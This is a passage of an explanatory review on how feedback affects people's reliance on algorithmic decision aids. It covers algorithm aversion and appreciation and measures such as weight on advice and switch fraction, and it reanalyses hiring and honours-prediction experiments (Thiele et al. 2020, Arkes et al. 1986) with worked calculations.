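# How Feedback Affects People's Reliance on Algorithmic Decision Aids

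## Decision aids, kinds of feedback and measures of reliance

A decision aid is a formula, rule or model that gives a person a prediction or recommendation, which the person may follow or ignore. Such aids exist for forecasting students' grades, diagnosing patients and ranking job applicants. Since the 1950s psychologists have collected evidence that even simple aids often predict better than experts, and have complained that experts still do not use them. An obvious remedy is to give people feedback on how accurate they have been, how accurate the aid has been, or both. In some experiments feedback raised people's reliance on the aid, while in others it lowered reliance or left it unchanged. These results are hard to reconcile partly because "feedback" covers at least six different messages and researchers measure "reliance" in at least four ways.

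### Why formulas usually predict better

An employer might have three numbers for each applicant, all on a scale from 0 to 10: a test score, school grades and an interview rating. The simplest formula adds them up. Applicant A, with 8, 6 and 4, gets 18, and applicant B, with 5, 7 and 8, gets 20, so B ranks higher. If past data show that the test predicts job performance best, the employer might use weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 instead. A then gets 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.6 and B gets 6.2, so A ranks higher. *Education Increases Decision-rule Use* (Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues, 2022) explains that weights can come from a statistical analysis of past employees, from published research or from experts' opinions. In each case, the same weights apply to every applicant. Psychologists call this mechanical combination. The usual alternative is holistic or clinical combination, in which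 the employer reads the file and forms an overall impression.

The main comparison of formulas and holistic judgment in hiring and admissions is a meta-analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*. They pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in which the formula used no information that the human judges lacked. For job performance, the formulas' predictions correlated .44 with the later result and the holistic predictions .28 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). For students' grades, the correlations were .58 and .48. For a mix of other academic results, such as finishing the degree, they were .47 and .46, though the holistic figure rests on only 161 students. Under the strictest correction for formulas that fit their own sample too closely, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes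 but never reversed.

Outside hiring and admissions, the advantage of formulas over human judgement looks smaller. Grove, Zald and colleagues' *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) covered studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially more accurate in fewer than half of the studies (33–47%, depending on the analysis). The evidence supports saying that formulas are usually, but not always, better.

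Simple formulas predict better than people largely because they are consistent. A manager may give great weight to the interview for one applicant and hardly any for the next. These shifts seem to reflect little real insight, since Kuncel and colleagues report that people typically add very little or no predictive value beyond a simple formula. The most striking evidence is an old finding that when researchers estimate the average weights behind an expert's past judgements and apply them mechanically, they get better predictions than the expert makes. People also get the average weights wrong, which further reduces their accuracy.

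### Aversion and appreciation

Most practitioners still don't let a formula make the prediction. In a 1987 survey of 163 industrial psychologists, only 2.5% did so, while 55.7% combined all the information in their heads and 41.8% looked at a formula's result before making their own prediction. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022), who cite those figures in *Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment*, ran newer surveys and focus groups and also found many practitioners who mostly judge holistically. Some had no formula available, some feared what clients and colleagues would think, and some believed that mixing both methods works best.

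Algorithm aversion means choosing human judgement over an algorithm that performs better, especially after seeing the algorithm err. The term comes from experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency to give more weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) introduced the term "algorithm appreciation", in a paper of the same name, after experiments in which the advice stayed the same and only its label changed. In one, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" (he weighed 164), and guessed again. Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for those who believed it came from other people. The pattern held for forecasts of song rankings and for guesses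 about whom a stranger would find attractive. When 119 researchers in the field predicted the result of the attraction experiment, they expected the reverse.

Two of their other results are more directly relevant to decision aids. When participants chose which estimate would determine their bonus, 88% preferred a statistical model's estimate to another participant's. When the alternative was their own estimate, the share fell to 66%. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be a preference for one's own judgment. In the other result, 70 national security professionals, many of whom made forecasts for their jobs, discounted advice from any source, so their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people who had the same algorithmic advice.

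None of these participants had seen how the algorithm performed, as Logg and colleagues stress. This largely resolves the apparent contradiction with the 2015 experiments, in which people became averse to the model after watching it make mistakes. Preferences also depend on the type of task. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, finds that people modestly prefer AI (d = 0.27, where d is the difference in standard deviations) when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they prefer humans (d = −0.50). MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), a summary of that work, gives fraud detection as an example of a task where people favour AI, and job interviews as one where they resist it.

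### Six kinds of feedback

Suppose an employer predicts that a new employee will score 70 out of 100 in a performance review, the formula predicts 62, and the employee later scores 58.

| Kind of feedback | What the person learns | Example of a message |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | The true result | "The employee scored 58." |
| Own-accuracy feedback | How far their own judgements were from the truth | "Your prediction was 12 points too high." |
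| Aid-accuracy feedback | How far the aid's predictions were from the truth | "The formula's prediction was 4 points too high." |
| Comparative feedback | Both accuracies side by side, case by case or as a total | "Over 20 employees you missed by 12 points on average, the formula by 8." |
| Calibration feedback | How confident they were, compared with how often they were right | "You were 85% sure on average and right 60% of the time." |
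| Formative feedback | Specific, non-judgemental information on what to change | "Your predictions follow the interview closely. Test scores predict performance better." |

In principle, outcome feedback gives people enough information to learn that the formula is usually more accurate than they are, and so to rely on it more. But they have to remember both predictions and keep track of the errors, and they also see the formula miss each time. People tend to draw lessons from a single miss, although it is weak evidence about the method because job performance depends on so much besides test scores. Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues review earlier experiments and report that outcome feedback made judgements in tasks of this kind less consistent, and hence less accurate. They also describe decision makers who believe they can learn from their prediction errors and spot the cases where a rule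 goes wrong, and argue that both beliefs are false for predictions of human performance.

Own-accuracy feedback is meant to reduce overconfidence, which is the amount by which a person's average confidence in their judgements exceeds the share that were correct. The person in the table who was 85% sure and 60% right is overconfident by 25 points. Someone who learns that they made large errors may look for help. But they may instead just lower their next estimate by 12 points, since the feedback doesn't show whether the formula would have done better. A person who happened to do well has a new reason to rely on their own judgement.

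Telling people how accurate the aid is should raise reliance among those who had underrated it. But many people start with high expectations. Before seeing any results, participants in the bonus experiment were more confident in the algorithm than in any human estimate. People with such expectations may be disappointed to learn that the aid misses by 8 points on average, unless they also know that their own average miss was 12.

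Comparative feedback supplies that missing figure, so in theory it is the kind most likely to increase reliance on an aid that predicts better than the person. Its format could matter a good deal. If the aid is closer in 13 cases out of 20, a total makes it look clearly better, but a case-by-case display also shows the person the seven cases where their own prediction was closer. They can use any of those cases to justify overriding the aid when they have a strong hunch. Someone who predicts better than the aid will, and should, rely on it less after seeing the comparison.

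Calibration feedback addresses only people's confidence. It may make overconfident people more willing to take advice by showing them that their certainty was unfounded. It may also reassure underconfident people, or lead people to report lower confidence without changing how they decide.

Formative feedback can raise or lower reliance, depending on its content. Showing people how their overrides hurt them should raise it. But people who learn from feedback to weigh the evidence properly need the aid less, so their reliance could fall even as their predictions move closer to the formula's. Whether an experimenter would detect that fall depends on how they measure reliance.

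### Four measures of reliance

Reliance is how much an aid influences a person's decisions, as shown by their behaviour rather than by the trust they report. Reliance and trust can differ. For example, a hurried clerk may follow a system they distrust.

The easiest measure of reliance is how closely a person's final decisions match the aid's output. For yes-or-no decisions, this is the share that agree, called the agreement fraction; for numerical predictions, it is the distance between the two numbers. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this measure cannot distinguish using the aid from happening to agree with it. For example, a manager might decide 20 applications alone, then see the aid's recommendations and have the chance to revise. Her initial decisions match the aid's in 12 cases, and she switches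 to the aid's answer in two of the other eight. Her agreement fraction is 14 out of 20, or 70%, which looks like heavy reliance, but it would have been 60% if she had never seen the aid's recommendations.

Researchers have two ways around this. One is to use a control group that never sees the aid and treat how often its decisions match the aid's as a baseline. Jackson, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Factors Influencing Use of a Decision*, found that the hiring predictions of people with the aid were significantly closer to the aid's than those of people without it. The other is to record a first judgement and count only the cases of initial disagreement. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), this "switch fraction" is the number of decisions switched to agree with the system divided by the number with initial disagreement. For the manager it is 2 out of 8, or 25%.

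Weight on advice does the same job for numbers. It is the share of the distance from a first estimate to the advice that a person moves after seeing the advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and settles on 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, a weight of 0.45. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it fully. The measure is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. For example, a move from 162 to 165 after advice of 163 gives a weight of 3. Logg and colleagues reset every value above 1 to 1 and every value below 0 to 0.

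A third approach makes the aid optional and counts how often people consult it, perhaps after a short wait or for a small fee. This measures demand for the aid, but people can consult it and then disregard its recommendation. They can also stop consulting it once they have learned to imitate its formula.

Finally, an experimenter can ask people to hand the decision over entirely, a measure that *Guidance Source Matters* (2025) lists as "delegation". The choice of whose estimate would set the bonus was of this type. Delegation requires much more reliance on the aid than the other measures do. A person who would move halfway towards the aid in every case might still refuse to let it decide, and would count as a heavy user by weight on advice but a non-user by delegation. Two experiments with different measures could therefore report opposite effects of the same feedback, and both could be correct.

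### More reliance and appropriate reliance

All four are measures of how much people use an aid. Appropriate reliance means following the aid when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong.

| | Person follows the advice | Person departs from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreed way to score reliance. About half of the experiments score final decisions with a scheme like the one in the table. About half count only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the aid's and one of the two was right. They measure how often people whose first answer was wrong switched to the correct advice, and how often people whose first answer was right kept it despite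 wrong advice.

The manager switched in two of her eight disagreements with the aid, so her switch fraction is 25% regardless of who was right. The second method also takes into account whether the advice was correct. Suppose the aid was right in five of the disagreements and she was right in three. If both switches were among the five, she accepted correct advice two times out of five and resisted wrong advice every time. If both were among the three, she accepted no correct advice and gave up two good decisions.

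Researchers disagree about what people should aim for. Raees and Papangelis hold that simply going along with a highly accurate system is compliance, not appropriate reliance. Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues recommend roughly that behaviour when using a formula to predict human performance, because nobody has shown that they can pick out its mistakes in advance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the issues by defining reliance as the probability of following the recommendation and treating the ability to tell good advice from bad as a separate matter with its own losses.

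Always following an aid can produce more correct decisions than overriding it selectively. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Following it every time yields 80 correct decisions and 20 instances of over-reliance. Each override adds a correct decision if the aid was wrong and removes one if it was right. Overriding therefore improves the total only if the aid is wrong in more than half of the cases the person overrides, even though it is wrong in only a fifth of all cases. Feedback that raises reliance helps people who cannot select cases that well, but it may reduce the number of correct decisions made by people who can.

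## A hiring experiment in which feedback made no difference

Feedback that makes hiring managers follow a formula more often should improve their choices if they can't tell in advance when the formula will be wrong. Thiele, Jackson and colleagues (2020) tested whether accuracy figures make people follow a formula more often in *Does Feedback Increase Decision Aid Use Among Hiring Professionals?*, a study of 900 people with hiring experience. After each of 20 decisions, some participants learned how far off their own predictions were, some how far off the formula's were, some both and some neither. The feedback did not detectably change how often their choices matched the formula's.

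The psychologist Nathan Kuncel had already argued in 2008 that selection experts rarely find out how accurate their decisions are, and that "hard-to-ignore" feedback could reduce their overconfidence. Thiele and colleagues also cite research in which people blamed their own errors on circumstances beyond their control, but the aid's errors on lasting flaws in the aid. An exact error figure should be harder to explain away. Kausel and Jackson (2020), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Applications of Judgment and Decision Making*, call the experiment the first empirical test of Kuncel's remedy. Jackson co-wrote both papers, and the description is a little generous because earlier experimenters had already given people outcome feedback.

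### Twenty pairs of candidates

Thiele and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks, and through panels run by the survey company Qualtrics. Everyone had a job and at least two years of hiring experience, with a median of five. The researchers excluded anyone who failed any of five attention checks.

Participants played the role of a hiring manager choosing between two candidates, 20 times over. For each candidate they saw three percentile ranks: one for cognitive ability, one for conscientiousness (roughly, being organised and dependable) and one for an unstructured interview. The researchers told them that cognitive ability is a good predictor of job performance, conscientiousness a moderate one and the interview a weak one. They also gave everyone this formula, with a worked example:

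$$\text{predicted performance} = 0.50 \times \text{cognitive ability} + 0.40 \times \text{conscientiousness} + 0.10 \times \text{interview}$$

In the paper's example pair, candidate A has ranks of 73, 55 and 19, and candidate B has 86, 59 and 98. Participants saw the weighted parts, 36.5 + 22 + 1.9 for A and 43 + 23.6 + 9.8 for B, and had to add them up themselves to get the totals, 60.4 and 76.4. They were free to use or ignore the formula when they predicted each candidate's performance, from 0% (worse than all other employees) to 100% (better than all of them), and picked one to hire.

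Two separate random assignments produced four groups:

| | Without aid-accuracy feedback | With aid-accuracy feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Without own-accuracy feedback** | No error figures | The formula's errors |
| **With own-accuracy feedback** | Their own errors | Both |

The printed example of the feedback uses a different pair of candidates. The participant had predicted 50% for both, and the formula had predicted 49.1% and 25.1%. The candidates' actual performance was 56% and 3%. The message reports each error in sentences such as "Your prediction for Candidate B was off by 47 percentage points." The participant's errors were 6 and 47 points, and the formula's were 6.9 and 22.1.

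Thiele and colleagues expected feedback on people's own accuracy to raise reliance by showing them that they needed help, and feedback on the aid's accuracy to raise it by showing that the formula was good. They expected the highest reliance among people who received both. Neither figure alone shows which method is better. With both, they argued, people would see that their own accuracy was low and the formula's was high, and would know what to change. They therefore call the combined message formative, although each half is only feedback about results.

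The combined message, however, gave comparative feedback case by case and contained no advice. It could guide people towards the formula only if the formula clearly did better, and whether it did depends on how much chance affected the candidates' performance.

### How much chance there was in the results

The candidates were fictional, so Thiele and colleagues generated their performance by computer. They started from the formula's prediction and added a random error on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a proportion *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 73% and about −1 for 27%. If *p* is the formula's prediction and *y* the candidate's actual performance, both as proportions, then

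$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + e$$

where *e* is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The computer converted the result back to a percentage and rounded it.

An error of that size is large. A candidate with a prediction of 50% ends up between 27% and 73% only about two-thirds of the time, and the formula misses such a candidate's performance by about 17 points on average. The average miss is smaller for predictions near either end of the scale, because performance can't fall outside it.

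For the pair with totals of 60.4 and 76.4, the formula recommends B. A's performance has a two-in-three chance of falling between 36% and 81%, and B's has the same chance of falling between 54% and 90%, so the ranges overlap heavily. The predictions are 0.42 and 1.17 in log-odds, a gap of 0.75. The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so B does worse than A when the errors favour A by more than 0.75/1.41 = 0.53 standard deviations, which happens about 30% of the time. A manager who followed the formula on 20 pairs like this one would hire the weaker candidate about six times.

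These misses would not matter much if people could see that their own were far worse. But the formula was on the screen, and anyone who took it as a starting point would have made errors similar to the formula's. Suppose a person's predictions scatter randomly around the formula's, with no special insight into the candidates. For candidates in the middle of the range, the comparison would look roughly like this:

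| Standard deviation of the person's predictions around the formula's | Person's average miss | Formula's average miss | Candidates on whom the person is closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 19 points | 17 points | 44% |
| 20 points | 23 points | 17 points | 38% |

Someone in the top row would see the formula do better by about 2 points on average, but the results vary far more than that between candidates. The feedback would show that the person had done better on 44 out of 100 candidates. The claim that the combined message "leaves little question" about which method is best doesn't hold for such a person, though it is more plausible for someone whose predictions differ more from the formula's.

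The researchers also did not provide a running total, so participants would have had to average the errors over 40 candidates themselves. Even with a perfect tally, a person with a scatter of 10 points would have appeared more accurate than the formula about 13 times in 100, by luck. With a scatter of 20 points, the formula would have come out ahead almost every time, so these people could have learned something from a total that was hard to see in the separate figures.

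People who saw only the formula's errors learned that it often missed by 17 points or more, but not that this was about as good as anyone could do. The printed example also makes the formula look better than most cases would have. Fewer than one in 100 candidates with a prediction of 25.1% would have a result as low as 3%, and that result makes the participant's guess of 50% look very poor.

Feedback in real hiring would be even noisier than in this task. If the three ranks were unrelated and evenly spread from 0 to 100, the formula would explain roughly 40% of the variation in performance here. In the meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues, formulas' predictions had a correlation of .44 with job performance, which means they explained about 19% of the variation. Real managers also wait months for results, and never learn how the people they rejected would have performed.

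### The main results

Thiele and colleagues measured reliance both by whether participants hired the candidate with the higher formula score and by how close their performance predictions were to the formula's. They calculated closeness as 100 minus the distance between the two predictions, then put it on a logarithmic scale. Their statistical models controlled for education, hiring experience and trust in the formula, which participants had rated before they began. The model for hiring choices also controlled for where each participant had been recruited.

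| Effect | Match in hiring choices | Match in performance predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Own-accuracy feedback | 0.01 (z = 0.68, p = .49) | −0.003 (t = −0.81, p = .42) |
| Aid-accuracy feedback | −0.01 (z = −0.37, p = .71) | 0.002 (t = 0.59, p = .55) |
| Trial (decision 1 to 20) | 0.002 (z = 0.62, p = .54) | −0.001 (t = −2.68, p < .01) |
| Own-accuracy feedback × trial | Not significant | 0.001 (t = 2.37, p = .02) |

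All three hypotheses failed. Neither kind of feedback raised reliance on either measure, and the combination did nothing extra.

The last row contains the only significant effect of feedback, which the researchers had not predicted. Over the 20 decisions, the predictions of people without own-accuracy feedback drifted away from the formula's, while the predictions of people with it stayed about the same distance away. Adding the coefficients gives a decline of about 0.002 per decision in the group without the feedback, or about 4% over the whole task (2–6% allowing for rounding), and no decline in the other group. On this evidence, own-accuracy feedback might stop people from gradually abandoning a formula, even if it doesn't persuade them to rely on it more.

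This result is a weak basis for conclusions. Thiele and colleagues describe the effects as practically zero, and the correlation between trial and match in predictions is only −.014, so trial accounts for about 0.02% of the variation. The two models together contain 12 terms that involve feedback. If feedback had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one term reaching p = .02 would still be about one in five. The general drift is also hard to interpret. Participants chose candidate B more often as the task went on (r = .18), perhaps because later pairs differed systematically from earlier ones or because participants grew tired of adding up the numbers.

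### Which effects the data exclude

A non-significant result can mean that an effect is absent or that the experiment was too small to detect it. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but readers can approximate them from the published figures. Dividing a coefficient by its z value gives the standard error, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the coefficient.

Rounding matters a lot here because a printed 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015. For own-accuracy feedback and hiring choices, the standard error is at most 0.015/0.675 = 0.022, and the widest possible interval runs from −0.029 to 0.059. The researchers used effects coding, which usually means −1 for people without the feedback and +1 for people with it. With those codes, the difference between the groups is twice the coefficient, or −0.06 to 0.12 in log-odds. If they used codes half that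 size, the difference would be half as large. A change of 0.12 in log-odds moves a match rate of 50% by 3 percentage points and one of 80% by about 2.

So the data rule out a rise of more than about 3 points or a fall of more than about 1.5 points from own-accuracy feedback. For aid-accuracy feedback, the same calculation rules out a rise of more than about 3 points or a fall of more than about 5. The second range is wider mainly because rounding loses more information when the z value is so close to zero.

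The paper gives no coefficient for the interaction between the two kinds of feedback, which was the direct test of the third hypothesis. That coefficient isn't needed to compare people who received both figures with people who received neither, because under this coding the interaction term has the same value in both groups and cancels out. The difference between these groups is twice the sum of the two main effects, 0.01 and −0.01, which is close to zero. If the two standard errors are about equal, as they should be in groups of similar size, comparative feedback changed the match rate by no more than about 3.5 points in either direction.

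The limits are tighter for performance predictions. If the researchers used the natural logarithm, their software's default, own-accuracy feedback raised the match score by at most 1% and aid-accuracy feedback by at most about 2%. The score can't exceed 100 before the logarithm is taken, so neither kind of feedback brought predictions more than about 2 points closer to the formula's.

These intervals may be too narrow. Each of the 900 people was in one feedback condition and made 20 decisions, and decisions by the same person tend to be similar. A comparison between 900 people would normally have fewer than 900 degrees of freedom, but the model for predictions has about 5,100 for the feedback effects. It may therefore have treated repeated decisions as more independent than they were, and the model for choices may have the same problem.

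In the extreme case, every participant would either always or never match the formula, so 20 decisions would contain no more information than one. With about 450 people on each side of the comparison, the margin of error would then be 6.5 points at most. If lasting differences between people made up a fifth of the variation, it would be about 3 points. Even in the extreme case, own-accuracy feedback could not have raised the match rate by much more than 7 points.

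A companion experiment shows that 7 points is a useful limit. In *Examining the Effects of Experience and Customization on Decision Aid Use*, Stremic, Thiele and Jackson (2018) gave 372 hiring professionals a version of the same 20-decision task. A randomly chosen half first gained experience with the formula. The coefficient for experience was 0.20 for hiring choices, 20 times that for own-accuracy feedback. With the same coding, that is a difference of up to 10 points in the match rate. The experienced group's predictions were also closer to the formula's. The measures can therefore detect a change in behaviour, and feedback did not change behaviour as much as experience did.

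### Matching the formula without using it

Even a narrow interval around zero applies only to the effect of feedback on agreement with the formula, and people in this experiment could easily agree with the formula without using it. Everyone knew which scores to weigh most heavily, and in most pairs any sensible weighting would lead to the same choice of candidate.

Someone who ignored the formula and averaged the three ranks would choose the same candidate as the formula in about 85% of pairs, again assuming that the ranks are unrelated and evenly spread. Someone who looked only at cognitive ability would do so in about 78%. The paper doesn't report how often participants' choices matched the formula's, and the experiment had no group without the formula to show how often people would have matched it anyway.

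The experiment could therefore have missed an effect of feedback. If feedback had persuaded one participant in ten to stop averaging and follow the formula completely, those participants' match rate would have risen from 85% to 100%, but the whole group's rate would have risen by only 1.5 points, well within the interval. If participants had instead been following their impressions of the interview, which would match the formula only about 55% of the time, persuading the same number to follow the formula would have raised the group's rate by 4.5 points.

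Thiele and colleagues accept that describing the predictors in advance may partly explain why the groups differed so little, but they doubt that it affected the tests of their hypotheses. They argue that participants weren't making full use of the information, since the two measures of match correlated at only .14. They also mention another explanation for that correlation. A participant who predicts 80% and 95% for the candidates whom the formula puts at 60.4% and 76.4% makes the same choice as the formula, even though both predictions are almost 20 points higher than the formula's. That participant may have used the information about the predictors well but expected employees in general to perform better.

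Participants' trust ratings give another reason to doubt the measures. Initial trust in the formula correlated .001 with match in hiring choices and −.028 with match in predictions. People can trust a formula without relying on it, but if agreement mostly reflected deliberate use of the formula, those who called it dependable at the start should have agreed with it at least slightly more often. Counting the predictions within a point of the formula's total would have been more informative, because few people would arrive at a number like 76.4 by intuition.

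The experiment also cannot show whether poor results would lead managers to look for a formula when they don't have one, or to accept one that their employer proposes, because participants had the formula on every screen. The multiplication was already done, so using the formula required two short sums per decision. Participants inclined to use it could do so from the first pair, and the feedback would then have shown that their errors were identical to the formula's.

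The researchers explain the null result by the fact that they tested experienced managers, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion did not select people for their work experience. Managers may rely more on intuition in a task they know. The data offer little support for this, since years of hiring experience were unrelated to trust in the formula (r = −.005) and to match in hiring choices (r = −.004). But everyone had at least two years of experience, so the study could have missed a difference between managers and novices.

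### When reliance grew over time

The task came from *Examining Factors Influencing Use of a Decision Aid in Personnel Selection* (Jackson, Young and colleagues, 2019), which varied how well the three scores predicted performance. Its main finding about learning was that people relied on the formula more and more over successive decisions when the scores predicted performance very well, which fits the calculation of chance above.

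Neumann, Niessen and Meijer (2021) describe both experiments in *Implementing evidence-based assessment and selection in organizations*, a review of ways to get employers to adopt better methods. In the first, 154 people with some hiring experience judged ten pairs of candidates and learned the outcomes. Half also received the formula and information on the validity of the scores. Depending on the condition, the scores explained 96% or 50% of the variation in performance. The second experiment, with 519 hiring professionals, added a condition in which the scores explained a more realistic 20%.

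A formula that explains 96% of the variation picks the better of two randomly chosen candidates about 94 times in 100, compared with about 75 times for one that explains 50% and about 65 times for one that explains 20%. A participant would see the 96% formula make perhaps one wrong choice in the experiment, so its quality would be obvious after a few decisions. Thiele and colleagues' formula, at roughly 40%, would be right about 72 times in 100. A person can be right nearly that often without it, and 20 decisions are too few to reveal the difference.

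Whether feedback caused the growth in reliance is less certain. Neumann, Niessen and Meijer believe that the experienced participants in the first experiment learned from the outcomes, because their predictions moved closer to the formula's over time. But everyone in that experiment saw the outcomes, so practice with the formula could have had the same effect, as it apparently did for Stremic and colleagues. The second experiment compared people with and without outcome feedback. Feedback made hiring choices less likely to match the formula and had no clear effect on performance predictions, though its effects varied in complicated ways with validity, the number of decisions and access to the formula.

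That second result seems to conflict with the null result of Thiele and colleagues, but the conflict may be small. The review doesn't report the size of the drop in matching choices, and the intervals above are consistent with a drop of a point or two. The messages also differed, because Thiele and colleagues told some participants the exact errors as well as the outcomes. Of the five studies in the review that gave people outcomes after each prediction, all but Thiele and colleagues' found that people used the formula less.

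Access to the formula brought people's predictions closer to the formula's in both of Jackson's experiments, a more reliable effect than any of the feedback had. According to the abstract of Jackson's (2016) dissertation on the same experiments, their predictions still differed from the formula's, and people varied in how they weighted the scores.

### Explaining why the formula works

Thiele and colleagues conclude that employers should not depend on feedback alone, and suggest trying more instruction on how to improve. Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues tested something close to that. They asked 171 people, most of them students, to predict the first-year grades of real applicants to a Dutch psychology programme. Participants saw each applicant's school grades, admission test score and personal statement, along with a formula's prediction based on the school grades and test score. The researchers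 told all participants that the formula explained 25.3% of the variation in first-year grades.

Some participants first watched a ten-minute video explaining that formulas are imperfect but predict better than people because they are consistent, and why adjusting a formula's predictions usually makes them worse. All participants then judged 20 applicants, and another 20 a month later, and saw the applicant's real grade after every prediction. The researchers included this feedback to make the experiment a harder test of the video, because they expected people to rely on the formula less after seeing its errors.

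In the first session, people who had watched the video stayed 0.72 standard deviations closer to the formula than the others did, and their predictions were 0.53 standard deviations more accurate. Some groups could also earn up to €5 for accurate predictions, which brought them slightly closer to the formula too. Outcome feedback had no visible effect within either session. People moved no closer to the formula between the first applicant and the twentieth, and their predictions did not improve.

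A month later the difference in reliance had shrunk to 0.44 standard deviations. The people who had seen the video had barely changed, but the others had moved closer to the formula, and the researchers could not establish why. The difference in accuracy had fallen to 0.14, too small to distinguish from chance. The formula's predictions correlated more strongly with the real grades than people's did, even when people had both the video and the payments. The gap in correlation was .10 for those people and .19 for people who had neither.

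The video and the error figures went to different people doing different tasks, so the two experiments don't compare them directly. The video also told viewers which strategy the researchers considered right, and some may have complied without being convinced. Still, it helped viewers interpret errors, which the figures alone did not. A participant in the hiring experiment who saw the formula miss by 22 points had to decide whether the formula was bad or the employee was unpredictable. People who watched the video had already been told, before the first miss, that even the best available method makes errors of this kind.

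## Two early experiments with opposite results

Two early experiments found that feedback had opposite effects on people's use of a decision rule. *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986) found that people followed a good rule less when they learned the outcome of each prediction. *Determinants of Decision Rule Use in a Production Planning Task* (Davis and Kottemann, 1995) found that people followed a rule more after seeing how they would have done with it. Both experiments offered a simple rule that outperformed most of the people using it, but the tasks and the feedback were very different.

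### Honours students and a 70% rule

Arkes and colleagues showed participants three grades for each of 20 students and asked which students had won honours. Participants also had a rule that predicted honours for students with at least two A's and no honours for the rest. They knew that the rule was right 70% of the time.

Nobody could improve on this rule except by luck because, as Neumann and colleagues explain, the researchers simulated the data so that any information the rule left out was random. Each departure from the rule therefore had a 30% chance of success. Thiele and colleagues' hiring task had the same property. Real decisions may not, since an admissions officer sometimes knows something useful that the formula leaves out. Neumann and colleagues think this limits how far the honours results apply elsewhere.

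Participants read one of three versions of the instructions, which said that the rule predicts better than human judgement, that human judgement predicts better, or that the two are about equal. The version favouring the rule warned that most people can't do better than 70% and that those who try do a lot worse.

People who received the warning used the rule more and predicted more accurately than people who read the other versions. But most participants still overrode the rule for some students and scored lower than if they had always followed it. They also departed from it more when they learned the outcomes than when they did not. Neumann and colleagues do not report the size of this effect.

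Some participants could also earn money, either 10 cents a prediction or a prize for the best score in a group of 16, but payment made their predictions less accurate. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, a review of 74 studies by Camerer and Hogarth (1999), reports that unpaid participants were right 66% of the time and paid participants 63%. Its summary table instead gives 70% for unpaid participants, 64% for those paid by the prediction and 66% for those competing for the prize. The table labels these as control-group results, so the two sets of figures may cover different people. Either way the loss was small, at 3 to 6 percentage points. According to Neumann and colleagues, payment reduced accuracy even among people who had been told that the rule was better.

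Accuracy is a useful check on reliance in the honours task. Participants had no useful information besides the rule, so a group could fall well below 70% only by departing from it. The check also helps because people evidently don't report their reliance very accurately. Neumann and colleagues based a seven-point self-rating of rule use on the one from 1986, and in their experiment the ratings correlated with people's measured distance from the formula at only −.40 in one session and −.48 in the other.

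### Baseball fans and a 75% rule

The other task in the 1986 paper tested whether knowledge of a subject makes people use a rule less. Sieck and Arkes (2005) describe the procedure in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*. Participants first took a quiz on the rules of baseball. Then, for each of 19 years, they had to say which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award. They saw each player's batting average, home runs, runs batted in and team's position in the standings. The researchers told them that always choosing the player from the highest-placed team would be right about 75% of the time.

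People who did well on the quiz relied on the rule less, picked fewer winners, and were more confident in their picks than people who did badly.

Departing from this rule reduced accuracy. Someone who rejected the rule's choice and picked at random between the other two players had only a 12.5% chance of being right. A fan who followed the rule for 70% of the awards and guessed this way for the rest would expect to get 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 12.5%, or about 56%, of them right. Because the awards were real, knowledge of baseball could have raised that figure, but it did not raise it enough to make up for ignoring the rule.

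The results suggest, but don't establish, that knowledge made people overconfident and that overconfidence made them neglect the rule. The researchers measured people's knowledge instead of assigning it, so fans may have overridden the rule for another reason, such as that they enjoy arguing about baseball awards. Sieck and Arkes call the evidence indirect, and they later tried to change people's confidence experimentally.

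### Changing strategy after a chance failure

Arkes and colleagues suggested that people who learn the outcomes abandon a rule that works because they are more likely to change their hypothesis after a wrong prediction. Changing makes sense when no chance is involved, such as when a key doesn't open a door. But in the honours task even the best available strategy failed three times in ten, and Sieck and Arkes point out that people who switch may not know they are giving up the optimal strategy.

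The cost is easy to calculate. Suppose a person follows the 70% rule in a share *q* of cases, chosen at random, and gives the opposite answer in the rest. They are right in 70% of the cases where they follow it and in 30% of the cases where they oppose it:

$$\text{share correct} = 0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

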